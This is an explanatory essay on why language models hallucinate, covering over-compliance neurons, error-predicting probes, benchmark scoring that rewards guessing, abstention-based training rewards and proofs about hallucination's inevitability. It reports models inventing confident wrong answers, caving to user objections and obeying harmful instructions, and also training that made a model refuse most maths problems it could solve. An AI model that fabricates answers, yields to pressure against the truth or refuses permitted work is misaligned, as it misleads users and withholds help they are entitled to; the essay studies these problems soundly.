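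The researchers also varied these neurons' activity from zero to three times its normal level. Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. Suppressing them reduced all four behaviors. Gao and colleagues therefore associate the neurons with "over-compliance", a tendency to prioritize giving users what they ask for over telling the truth.

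Suppressing over-compliance to reduce hallucination could make summaries worse. In the test of misleading text, Gao and colleagues give the model a passage with a false claim, such as one about Marie Curie, and count it as a failure if the model accepts the claim. But a faithful summary has to report what the passage claims. Neurons that make a model follow a misleading passage may also help it follow an accurate one. Gao and colleagues didn't test this on summaries, but they say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination without making the model less helpful.

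In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search on two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. The neurons again predicted errors. For Gemma, the AUC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. Switching off nine of the neurons in Gemma reduced its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off seven in MedGemma reduced its accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Amplifying them didn't raise accuracy either.

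These drops were statistically significant, and switching off random neurons in the same layers didn't reproduce them. The neurons therefore have some effect on answers, but switching them off made the models slightly less accurate. The test can't show whether the models also guessed less, because it counts both refusals and wrong guesses as incorrect.

The retest also casts doubt on the idea that the probes found a distinct set of neurons responsible for hallucination. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons that the probes selected had activity that correlated strongly with that of neurons they left out. Because the probes look for as few neurons as possible, they may pick one set when another would predict hallucination just as well, and neurons that predict hallucination don't necessarily cause it. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on resampled data, they got only partly overlapping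 sets of neurons, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

### Reading errors from internal activity

Other probes use much more of the network's activity. Sun and colleagues tested three of them on answers and summaries drawn from supplied documents. On RAGTruth, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the probe and the model. On Dolly, a smaller collection of similar tasks, it was between 0.50 and 0.71, and all three probes were close to chance for Llama 3 8B. We therefore can't trust a probe that works on one set of documents to work on another without testing it again.

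A probe may also be detecting something other than error, such as the obscurity of a question, because models get obscure questions wrong more often. Even so, the probes' success shows that a model's internal activity often contains usable evidence that an answer is likely to be wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the models' activity contained that evidence for many of the questions they got wrong ten times out of ten, yet the models never said they didn't know.

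## Why do models guess when they are unsure?

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests developers use give no credit for that answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for more context.

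### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would earn more on average than declining to answer.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs one point. The guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. More generally, if the chance of being right is $p$ and the penalty for an error is $L$, guessing pays when

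$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold $t$ of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes prompts with a penalty of 100, so a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. A test can create the same incentive by giving points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

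The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one. Under that scoring, o4-mini averages −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05, both lower than the 0 a program would score by always abstaining.

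Few benchmarks penalise errors in this way. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten used in popular leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. It uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a made-up answer.

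Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Developers also run tests that outsiders can't examine. Still, right-or-wrong scoring affects models because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. Many also use right-or-wrong scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

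### A check that cuts errors and lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested a useful fix on four leading models from late 2025 to see how this scoring might discourage its use. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the software returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

In this table, the penalised score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so accuracy minus the penalised score gives the share of wrong answers, to within about a percentage point.

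| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Penalised score, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per hundred questions. Most people would probably accept that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a worse model. The penalty for wrong answers doesn't have to be large to change this. If a right answer earns one point, the check raises GPT-5's score once a wrong answer loses more than 7/30 of a point, or about a quarter. Gemini 3 Pro needs the highest penalty of the four models, about half a point.

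The check catches only errors that vary between attempts. GPT-5 was still wrong on about 14% of the questions, because it sometimes gave the same wrong answer twice or judged two different answers to be consistent.

### Telling the model how it will be graded

If a test deducts points for wrong answers without disclosing the penalty beforehand, the model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the prompt. A prompt might explain that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The researchers want developers of existing benchmarks to add such instructions, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

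Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's penalised score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the consistency check raised it to 0.30. With open rubrics, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, however, the model was instructed never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead, which raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51.

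GPT-5-mini shows the effect of open rubrics more clearly. When one instruction in the prompt stated that abstaining earned nothing, the model's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. So its earlier abstentions did not mean that it had less knowledge than o4-mini.

The four leading models generally abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

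Smaller models seem to have more trouble following a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

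The models' decisions therefore depended more on having the option not to answer than on the stakes. A developer who saw only the jump to 91% might wrongly conclude that the rule had worked. Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold, but the threshold still barely affected their decisions. This suggests that poor estimates of their own uncertainty weren't the only problem.

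Making models larger may not be enough to stop them from guessing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models of varying capability on school mathematics, graduate-level science and expert questions. As the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, the models kept answering almost everything, even when they should have abstained on most questions. This result is bleaker than the SimpleQA one, and differences in the models, questions and prompts could all have contributed.

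Software outside the model could apply the threshold instead. Moon adjusted the models' estimates of their own correctness to match their actual success rates, then released only answers whose adjusted estimates were above the threshold. This did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when he set the adjustment using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse than that line at a threshold of 75%. Someone who wanted to use this method on contracts would need to test it on them first.

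### Training models to abstain

A prompt has to work against habits the model learned in training, so several groups have changed the training reward instead. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is especially useful because it compares two rewards using the same models and training questions.

In one training method, the model writes several responses to the same question. The training program compares each response's reward with the group's average and makes above-average responses more likely. The right-or-wrong version of this method gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both get −1, so training doesn't favor "I don't know" over a wrong answer.

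The three-way version gives 0 for abstaining, so "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a correct one. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its attempts keep failing and to answer those where some attempts succeed.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions. Each prompt included documents that software had retrieved to help answer the question.

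| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Right-or-wrong rewards almost eliminated abstention. This is better evidence that scoring causes guessing than the SimpleQA experiment, which shows only that measuring accuracy can make a useful check look bad. The three-way reward produced far fewer errors than the right-or-wrong reward, but its share of correct answers was 7.8 percentage points lower. Compared with the original model, it reduced errors and increased accuracy, except that without retrieved documents, accuracy slipped from 32.1% to 31.0% while errors fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

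How often a model guesses also depends on the reward it gets for abstaining. On questions from the collection used in training, a reward of 0 led the model to abstain 24.0% of the time and give wrong answers 19.4% of the time. Raising the reward to 0.5 cut errors to 15.8% but raised abstentions to 33.7%, and overall accuracy fell. The best setting depends on how much worse an error is than a missing answer, which varies between users.

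Abstention can also spread to tasks where it isn't needed. Wei and colleagues tested an earlier method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to write "I don't know" for questions it has repeatedly failed. The resulting model declined to answer 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83.0% of them. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6%.

Other researchers have had trouble with the three-way reward. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs that collapsed into constant abstention. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each of those groups pushes the model towards abstaining. If the model starts to abstain every time, all the responses in a group earn the same reward and it stops learning. Wei and colleagues' models didn't collapse, so the method doesn't always lead to collapse. *KARL* adjusts the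 reward to what the model knows, and *TIAR* (2026) adjusts it to the difficulty of the question.

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one to give an answer with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the chance of being right is 30%, claiming complete confidence earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Stating 30% earns 0.09. In general, an honest confidence earns $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

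Their test resembled the problem of an incomplete source. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. With ordinary right-or-wrong training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37. The model was right 63.0% of the time, so the gap would have been the same if its stated confidence had been 100% on every question. The new reward reduced the gap to 0.03, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%.

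On six other kinds of question, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model with ordinary training. A gap of 0.21 is still too large for anyone to take a stated "80%" literally. The method also doesn't stop the model from giving bad answers, since the reader or another program still has to decide what to do when the model's confidence is low.

### Disputes over the explanation

When OpenAI announced the 2025 preprint, it said that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer can't abstain on its own, because it must always produce another token and has no representation of what it does and doesn't know. They conclude that rewards can change only the style of its output. They favour a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces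 the model to abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

The first part of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is weak. "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and they accept that a model can learn to produce it. Wei and colleagues' model abstained 84.5% of the time on a set of questions that almost no method could answer. The claim that models have no internal sign of their own ignorance also seems to conflict with the fact that probes can predict wrong answers from a model's activity.

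Their claim that a reward can't supply missing information is better supported. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes a similar point about its own scoring rule, which gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The Licensing Oracle is also limited because it can approve only what its database covers.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, lack of knowledge and the reward for answering, but do not separate them experimentally. The *TruthRL* comparison partly separates them for small models, since only the reward differed. Nobody outside the big AI companies can easily run the same comparison on a leading chatbot.

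Users may also want an answer even when the model is unsure. With the consistency check, GPT-5 left about 44% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, which would frustrate many paying users. If they switch to a chatbot that guesses, changing the benchmarks won't help much. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right amount of caution varies, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Open rubrics test whether a model can adjust to stated stakes, but in ordinary use it has to infer them.

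Kalai, Nachum and Zhang worked at OpenAI when they did the research, as their *Nature* paper discloses, and the fourth researcher, Vempala, was at Georgia Tech. Blaming shared benchmarks is convenient for a company whose products guess, especially since OpenAI chooses which scores to optimise and publish. It released GPT-5-mini even though o4-mini had higher accuracy on SimpleQA, so benchmarks evidently don't force a developer to release the model that guesses most. This is a reason to doubt how much the benchmarks are to blame, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, and the results for GPT-5 are not flattering to OpenAI.

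### Leaving out a doubtful detail

A summary contains many details, unlike the answer to a trivia question, so a model that is unsure about one of them can still write the rest. Suppose a model summarizing the drug-trial report has a 70% chance of being right if it writes that two participants withdrew. It could leave out the withdrawals, or write that two people appear to have withdrawn and that the reader should check. It could also write "some participants withdrew", which still alerts the reader to the withdrawals without giving a number that might be wrong.

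Whether training favours any of these depends on how the grader treats omissions. Suppose a correct detail earns one point, a wrong one loses $L$, and leaving the detail out loses $k$. Including it pays when

$$p - (1-p)L > -k, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L-k}{1+L}.$$

If a correct detail earns one point, an error loses one point, and an omission loses nothing, the model should include details that are more than 50% likely to be right. If an omission loses half a point, the threshold falls to 25%. If an omission loses as much as an error, the model should include any detail with a chance of being right.

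Graders that miss errors have a similar effect. Suppose a grader gives one point for each correct detail, deducts one for each error it notices, and ignores omissions. If it misses half of the wrong details and gives them full credit, a wrong detail scores zero on average, the same as leaving it out, so adding details can only help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models used as judges tend to favour longer responses even when they contain errors, and often accept fluent falsehoods.

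Some of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey plausibly push models to guess. WildBench lists missing key information alongside hallucinations as a reason for a middling score. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, includes a request to summarize a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words. A model with only 200 words of well-supported material has to write another 100 words without that support. Tests that measure only faithfulness have the opposite problem, since they reward saying less.

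The training experiments with supplied documents come closest to summarising, but they used questions with short answers that a program could mark. Rewarding summaries this way would require a grader that checks every claim and identifies which omissions matter. It would be easier to adapt a consistency check, which would compare two summaries and remove details that differ. However, it would miss an error such as "The drug reduces pain" if it appeared in both summaries.

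Guessing is also a poor explanation for that sentence. The report states the trial's limits, so a model that omits them isn't guessing at missing information. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage the sentence only if the grader counted the omission as an error.

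## Has hallucination been proved unavoidable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. Journalists and an online encyclopedia have treated results like this as a fundamental limit of these models. The mathematics is sound, but the situation it describes is far more unusual than a chatbot summarising a report.

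### A truth chosen to disagree

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a function that takes any string of text and returns another. The function must be computable, meaning that a program could work out each output in finite time. They define a "formal world" in which every input $s$ has exactly one correct output, $f(s)$. A model hallucinates in that world if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

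The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It sets up a table with a row for each model and a column for each input. In this small invented example, the outputs are numbers, and those on the diagonal are in bold.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 4 |
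| Model C | 5 | 3 | **3** |
| First truth | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second truth | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The first truth is made by adding 1 to each number on the diagonal. Model A is then wrong on input 1, model B on input 2 and model C on input 3, although each is right on the other two. The full table has infinitely many rows and columns, so a fourth model would be wrong on input 4, and so on. Each stage of each model's training has its own row, so a model is still wrong on some input after further training.

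One error per model would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues also prove that every model makes infinitely many errors. For each input, they choose a truth that differs from the answers of all the models listed so far. The second truth in the table does this by adding 1 to the largest of those answers. On input 3, the models answer 4, 4 and 3, so the truth is 5. Model A is then wrong on every input from 1 onwards, model B from 2 and model C from 3, and there are infinitely many inputs.

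This argument covers any list of models that a program could generate. According to Xu and colleagues, one such list includes all existing language models, because they all run within a certain kind of time limit. But no such list can include every computable model. The truth constructed so that every model on the list gets something wrong is itself easy to compute, so some program that isn't on the list answers every input correctly. For a model that isn't on the list, Xu and colleagues start a new list containing only that model and construct a new truth that the model gets wrong. Every model is therefore wrong in some world, but that world can differ between models.

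The same construction applies to a pocket calculator. If the calculator outputs 4 for 2 + 2, the proof defines the correct answer as 5, which doesn't show that calculators are bad at addition. The proof also doesn't use tokens, weights or training data, so it can't show that hallucination results from the way language models produce text.

Bowen Xu makes a similar objection in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), although he shares the three researchers' conclusion. He imagines a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1 and, when it answers 2, says the answer is 3. Once the model has learned to say 3, the tester changes the answer to 4. The tester also counts "I don't know" as wrong. Xu also objects to the assumption that each input has a single correct output, since people can express the same meaning in many ways. This assumption fits summarization especially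 poorly, because even a short report has many faithful summaries.

Xu and colleagues also give more realistic examples, in which the correct answer takes too long to compute. One is listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are $2^n$ such strings, which is over a million when $n$ is 20 and doubles with each extra letter. A model whose running time grows more slowly than $2^n$ will fail once $n$ is large enough. This is a real limit, but the model could reply that the list is too long, and few summaries need exponential time to write.

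Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their paper doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, and copying "12%" from a four-sentence report is surely one of those problems. They nevertheless call it a "direct corollary" that language models can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids or human control. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from their theorem, because the theorem applies equally to the software that controls a car's brakes.

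### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof and strengthen it. In their version, every computable model hallucinates on an infinite set of inputs when judged against the same truth, which no program could compute. But they argue that the result has no practical importance, because the total probability of an infinite set of inputs can be as small as one likes.

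Suppose the inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and input $i$ has probability $(1/2)^{i+1}$. Half of all requests are for input 0, a quarter for input 1 and an eighth for input 2. If a model is wrong on every input from input $m$ onwards, it is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but the probability of an error is only $(1/2)^m$. That is about one request in 1,000 when $m$ is 10, and about one in a million when $m$ is 20.

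Suzuki and colleagues allow each input $s$ to have a whole set of acceptable outputs, $F_0(s)$. They define the hallucination probability of a model $h$ as

$$\text{HP}(h) = \Pr\big(h(S) \notin F_0(S)\big),$$

where $S$ is an input drawn at random from those that users send. They prove that a training method exists that can push this probability below any level above zero, with as much confidence as the developer wants. The proof assumes nothing about grammar or meaning, and the truth doesn't even have to be computable.

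It does assume a lot about the training data. There must be enough examples, they must come independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and their answers must always be acceptable. To know in advance how many examples are enough, a developer needs some information about input lengths, such as a guarantee that no more than 0.5% of inputs are longer than ten characters. Without such a guarantee, adding data will still work eventually, but the developer can't know beforehand how much it will take.

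The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores every example, repeats the stored answer when the same input comes up again, and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, it has seen nearly all the short inputs that people are likely to send, and the length guarantee makes long ones rare. Let $a$ be the number of characters in the alphabet and $q$ the largest possible share of inputs longer than $n$ characters. To get the hallucination probability below $2q$, with a confidence of at least $1 - 2q$, it is enough to have

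$$m > \frac{a^{n+1}}{q} \ln \frac{a^{n+1}}{2q}$$

training examples.

For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, with $n = 10$ and $q = 0.005$, the formula requires about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ examples to get the error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. These inputs are only about as long as "what is it". The drug-trial report has nearly 200 characters, and the number of possible strings of that length has about 270 digits, so a program that had memorised its training data would return a blank for almost every new document.

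Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about language, the amount of data any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with input length. They think real models need less, because natural language has patterns a model can exploit, but they have no theorem that uses those patterns.

Their argument succeeds as a reply to Xu and colleagues. The diagonal proof is compatible with an error rate of one in a million, so it can't explain why a chatbot makes errors in 10% of its summaries. But Suzuki and colleagues haven't shown that anyone can build a summariser with such a low rate, and they say that the right combination of data and method may not be realistic to prepare.

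### Validity and breadth

Other research examines whether a model that learns from valid examples can avoid errors without becoming repetitive. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game between a learner and an opponent. The opponent secretly chooses a "language", meaning any infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates known to the learner. It then reveals the language's strings one by one. After each string, the learner has to produce a new one from the same language, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making errors.

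Researchers have known since the 1960s that a learner in this position often can't work out which language the opponent chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such a learner can still learn to produce valid strings. Their result holds for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that is finite or whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose there are two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. If every example so far has had an even length, the learner can't tell which language is right, but it can safely produce more strings of even length because they are valid in both. However, it may then be leaving out half of the valid strings. With only two candidates, this problem is temporary, since an example of odd length would rule out the second language. With infinitely many, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method may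 have to keep restricting itself to narrower sets of strings forever. It also has no way to detect when it has made its last error.

They left open whether a better method could avoid this loss of breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that no method can for most interesting collections of languages. If learners can't identify the right language in a collection, no system that writes one token at a time can eventually produce all the unseen valid strings and nothing else. This is true however much computation the system does per token, even if it uses tools such as a code interpreter. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar results. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the conclusion to every formal definition of breadth in the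 earlier work.

However, a model doesn't have to produce every valid string to be useful. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) treats breadth as a matter of degree. For example, if the valid strings are the whole numbers and a model produces only the even ones, it covers half of them. Researchers are still studying how much breadth a model can keep while eventually avoiding all errors. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines this question using two notions of density.

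The trade-off also depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also sees invalid strings, labelled as invalid, can achieve both validity and full breadth for any countable collection of languages. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide this information. They prove success only in the limit, so we can't tell from the theorem how much feedback a real model would need.

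*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) instead allows a model to keep making errors forever, provided they are rare enough. For example, a model that makes an error on its 10th output, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on never stops making errors, but it makes only six in its first million outputs. The paper proves that for some collections a model's error rate can approach zero, even though no model can stop making errors altogether.

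The same paper describes a collection of languages for which no error rate below 100% is achievable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem implies that this collection isn't countable. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, so this extreme case has little relevance to ordinary software.

### Documents unlike the training data

Suzuki and colleagues assume that future inputs will resemble the training data. Bowen Xu argues that an intelligent system can't rely on this, because it has to work in an "open world" where tasks and conditions may change unpredictably. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that has been fed every morning and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

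Bowen Xu divides hallucinations into two types. Some contradict facts in the training data, and developers can in principle correct them with more training. Others come from generalising wrongly to new cases, and he considers these inevitable. A separate hallucination detector wouldn't solve the problem, since it too would have to generalise to new cases.

The conclusion of this philosophical argument is stronger than its premise supports. Past experience can't guarantee that a model's next answer will be right, but that doesn't mean the answer will be wrong. Some errors do seem very likely over an unlimited range of tasks, but the argument provides no estimate of how many. Bowen Xu also accepts that developers can often make hallucinations rare or negligible in a narrow enough domain.

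He also thinks abstaining is an inadequate solution, because a useful system has to go beyond what it has memorised. For example, a system given $1 + 1 = 2$ and $x \times 2 = x + x$ should be able to work out $1 \times 2$. That is a reasonable demand, but it is a poor example of a risky generalisation, because the answer follows from the two statements without any guessing. A summariser can often avoid guessing too, because the source contains what it needs.

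### What a model can avoid by abstaining

In the OpenAI announcement, Kalai and colleagues said that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find. Both can be true because a model can decline to answer those questions.

According to the announcement, it may also be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, but one with limited ability has to estimate which questions it can answer.

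Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although by their formal definition "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. They argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world, but they have again chosen that world to make the model wrong.

OpenAI's claim is therefore correct, but it doesn't cover how many questions a model would have to leave unanswered. It also relies on the model being uncertain whenever it is wrong, but GPT-5 sometimes gave the same wrong answer twice on SimpleQA.

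Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. The system replies to yes-or-no questions with "Yes", "No" or "Abstain", and only a wrong "Yes" or "No" counts as a hallucination. His example uses formal theories of arithmetic in which some statements can be proved, some disproved, and the rest neither proved nor disproved.

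Imamura shows that no computable system can say "Yes" to every statement with a proof and "No" to every statement with a disproof, even if it may abstain on all the rest. If one could, the statements to which it said "Yes" would form a computable set that included everything provable and nothing disprovable, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists. A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

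The result doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle determine whether any given statement is true. Xu and colleagues still list this task as prone to hallucination, because it can take an enormous amount of time. Imamura doesn't claim to prove a new theorem of computability, and he says that his result doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

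### Can a summariser avoid error?

None of these proofs is specifically about summaries, so applying them to summaries requires inference. No theorem can show that every summariser must add unsupported statements, because a program that returns only the first sentence of any document never adds anything that isn't in the document. For the drug-trial report, it would return "For eight weeks, 120 adults with chronic pain took the drug every day." Its output could still mislead for other documents, for example if the writer went on to reject the first sentence.

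The diagonal proof fails for a program that summarizes a source by copying its first sentence. The proof works only if any answer can be declared wrong, but the source determines which summary statements are faithful, and it always contains its own first sentence. The same applies to a better summary, such as one that repeats a trial report's finding that "pain scores fell by 12%". That statement can't be declared unfaithful without changing the report.

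To extend the diagonal proof to summaries, someone would have to show that no program can produce useful statements that the source supports. Some statements are impossible to check in general, but a summariser can leave them out. For example, no method can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but a summariser can describe what a program's code is for without saying whether it stops. Imamura's theorem also applies only weakly to summarisers, because it concerns a system that must answer a fixed set of questions, and a summariser has some choice about what to say.

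A summariser also doesn't need breadth as Kalavasis and colleagues define it, which is the ability to produce every valid text. A reader needs only one good summary of each document. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can eventually give a valid response to each prompt, as long as every candidate language offers arbitrarily long responses to it. But "This document describes a drug trial" would count as a valid response. A developer who trained a model to avoid every risky statement might get summaries like that, which would leave out much of what readers need, and these theorems don't measure that loss.

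It is much harder to say whether a useful, general and abstractive summariser can avoid error. The first-sentence program leaves out the result of the trial, the withdrawals and the call for larger studies. A model has to select and combine information to include them in new wording, and can make a mistake at each step. A general summariser must also do this for unfamiliar documents, such as a report that uses "response" in a technical sense the model has rarely encountered. Bowen Xu's argument is most relevant here, although we can't use it to estimate how often the model would misread the word.

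The statistical lower bound for calibrated models needn't apply to a summariser after post-training. The other theorems don't imply that such a summariser must make errors, but they also don't provide a practical way to build one that makes none. A summariser that was wrong once in a million documents would be consistent with all of these results.

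## Why is hallucination hard to debug as software is debugged?

No proof rules out a summariser that is almost never wrong, so a developer might hope to build one by ordinary debugging, collecting false sentences and correcting the cause of each. A popular argument says this can't work:

1. A bug is a departure from what programmers wrote a program to do.
2. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process.
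3. Programmers wrote the program to carry out that process, so a false sentence isn't a departure from it.
4. There is therefore no faulty routine to remove.

Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the view that hallucination is how large language models (LLMs) normally work, in a December 2023 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. "In some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do," he wrote. He called the models "dream machines" and said that people speak of hallucination only when a dream turns out to be false. An error that looks like a bug is "just the LLM doing what it always does". Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* also quotes his remark that hallucination is the technology's "greatest feature", presumably because the ability to write new sentences also lets a program write false ones.

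In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater similarly argue from philosophy that ChatGPT produces text that "looks truth-apt without any actual concern for truth". They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition, in which a liar misrepresents the facts, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may say something true. On this view, ChatGPT's correct sentences are bullshit as much as its false ones.

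In *The definition of insanity is doing the same thing over and over*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that hallucinations are "absolutely core to how LLMs work" because ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Grok all produce them. If only ChatGPT did, people could blame a bug. The pattern suggests a shared cause, but these companies share training methods and benchmarks as well as a basic design, so it doesn't show which of these is responsible.

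### A thermometer has no faulty routine either

Karpathy's conclusion was milder than the one people often draw from him. According to The Decoder, he accepted that hallucinations can be a problem in an assistant and saw ways to make assistants more reliable. This distinction between a model and a product weakens the first premise. A network that outputs "21" has done the arithmetic its programmers specified, but the company is selling a tool for summarising documents, and the tool has failed. Programmers would usually call that a bug too, since many bugs occur in programs that follow their code exactly but don't do what anyone wanted.

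The second premise is true, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose a payroll program has one wrong figure in its tax table. It calculates right and wrong payslips with the same routine, but someone can still fix it by correcting the figure. A language model is harder to fix because nobody knows how to find the equivalent of the wrong figure, which is a separate claim from the second premise.

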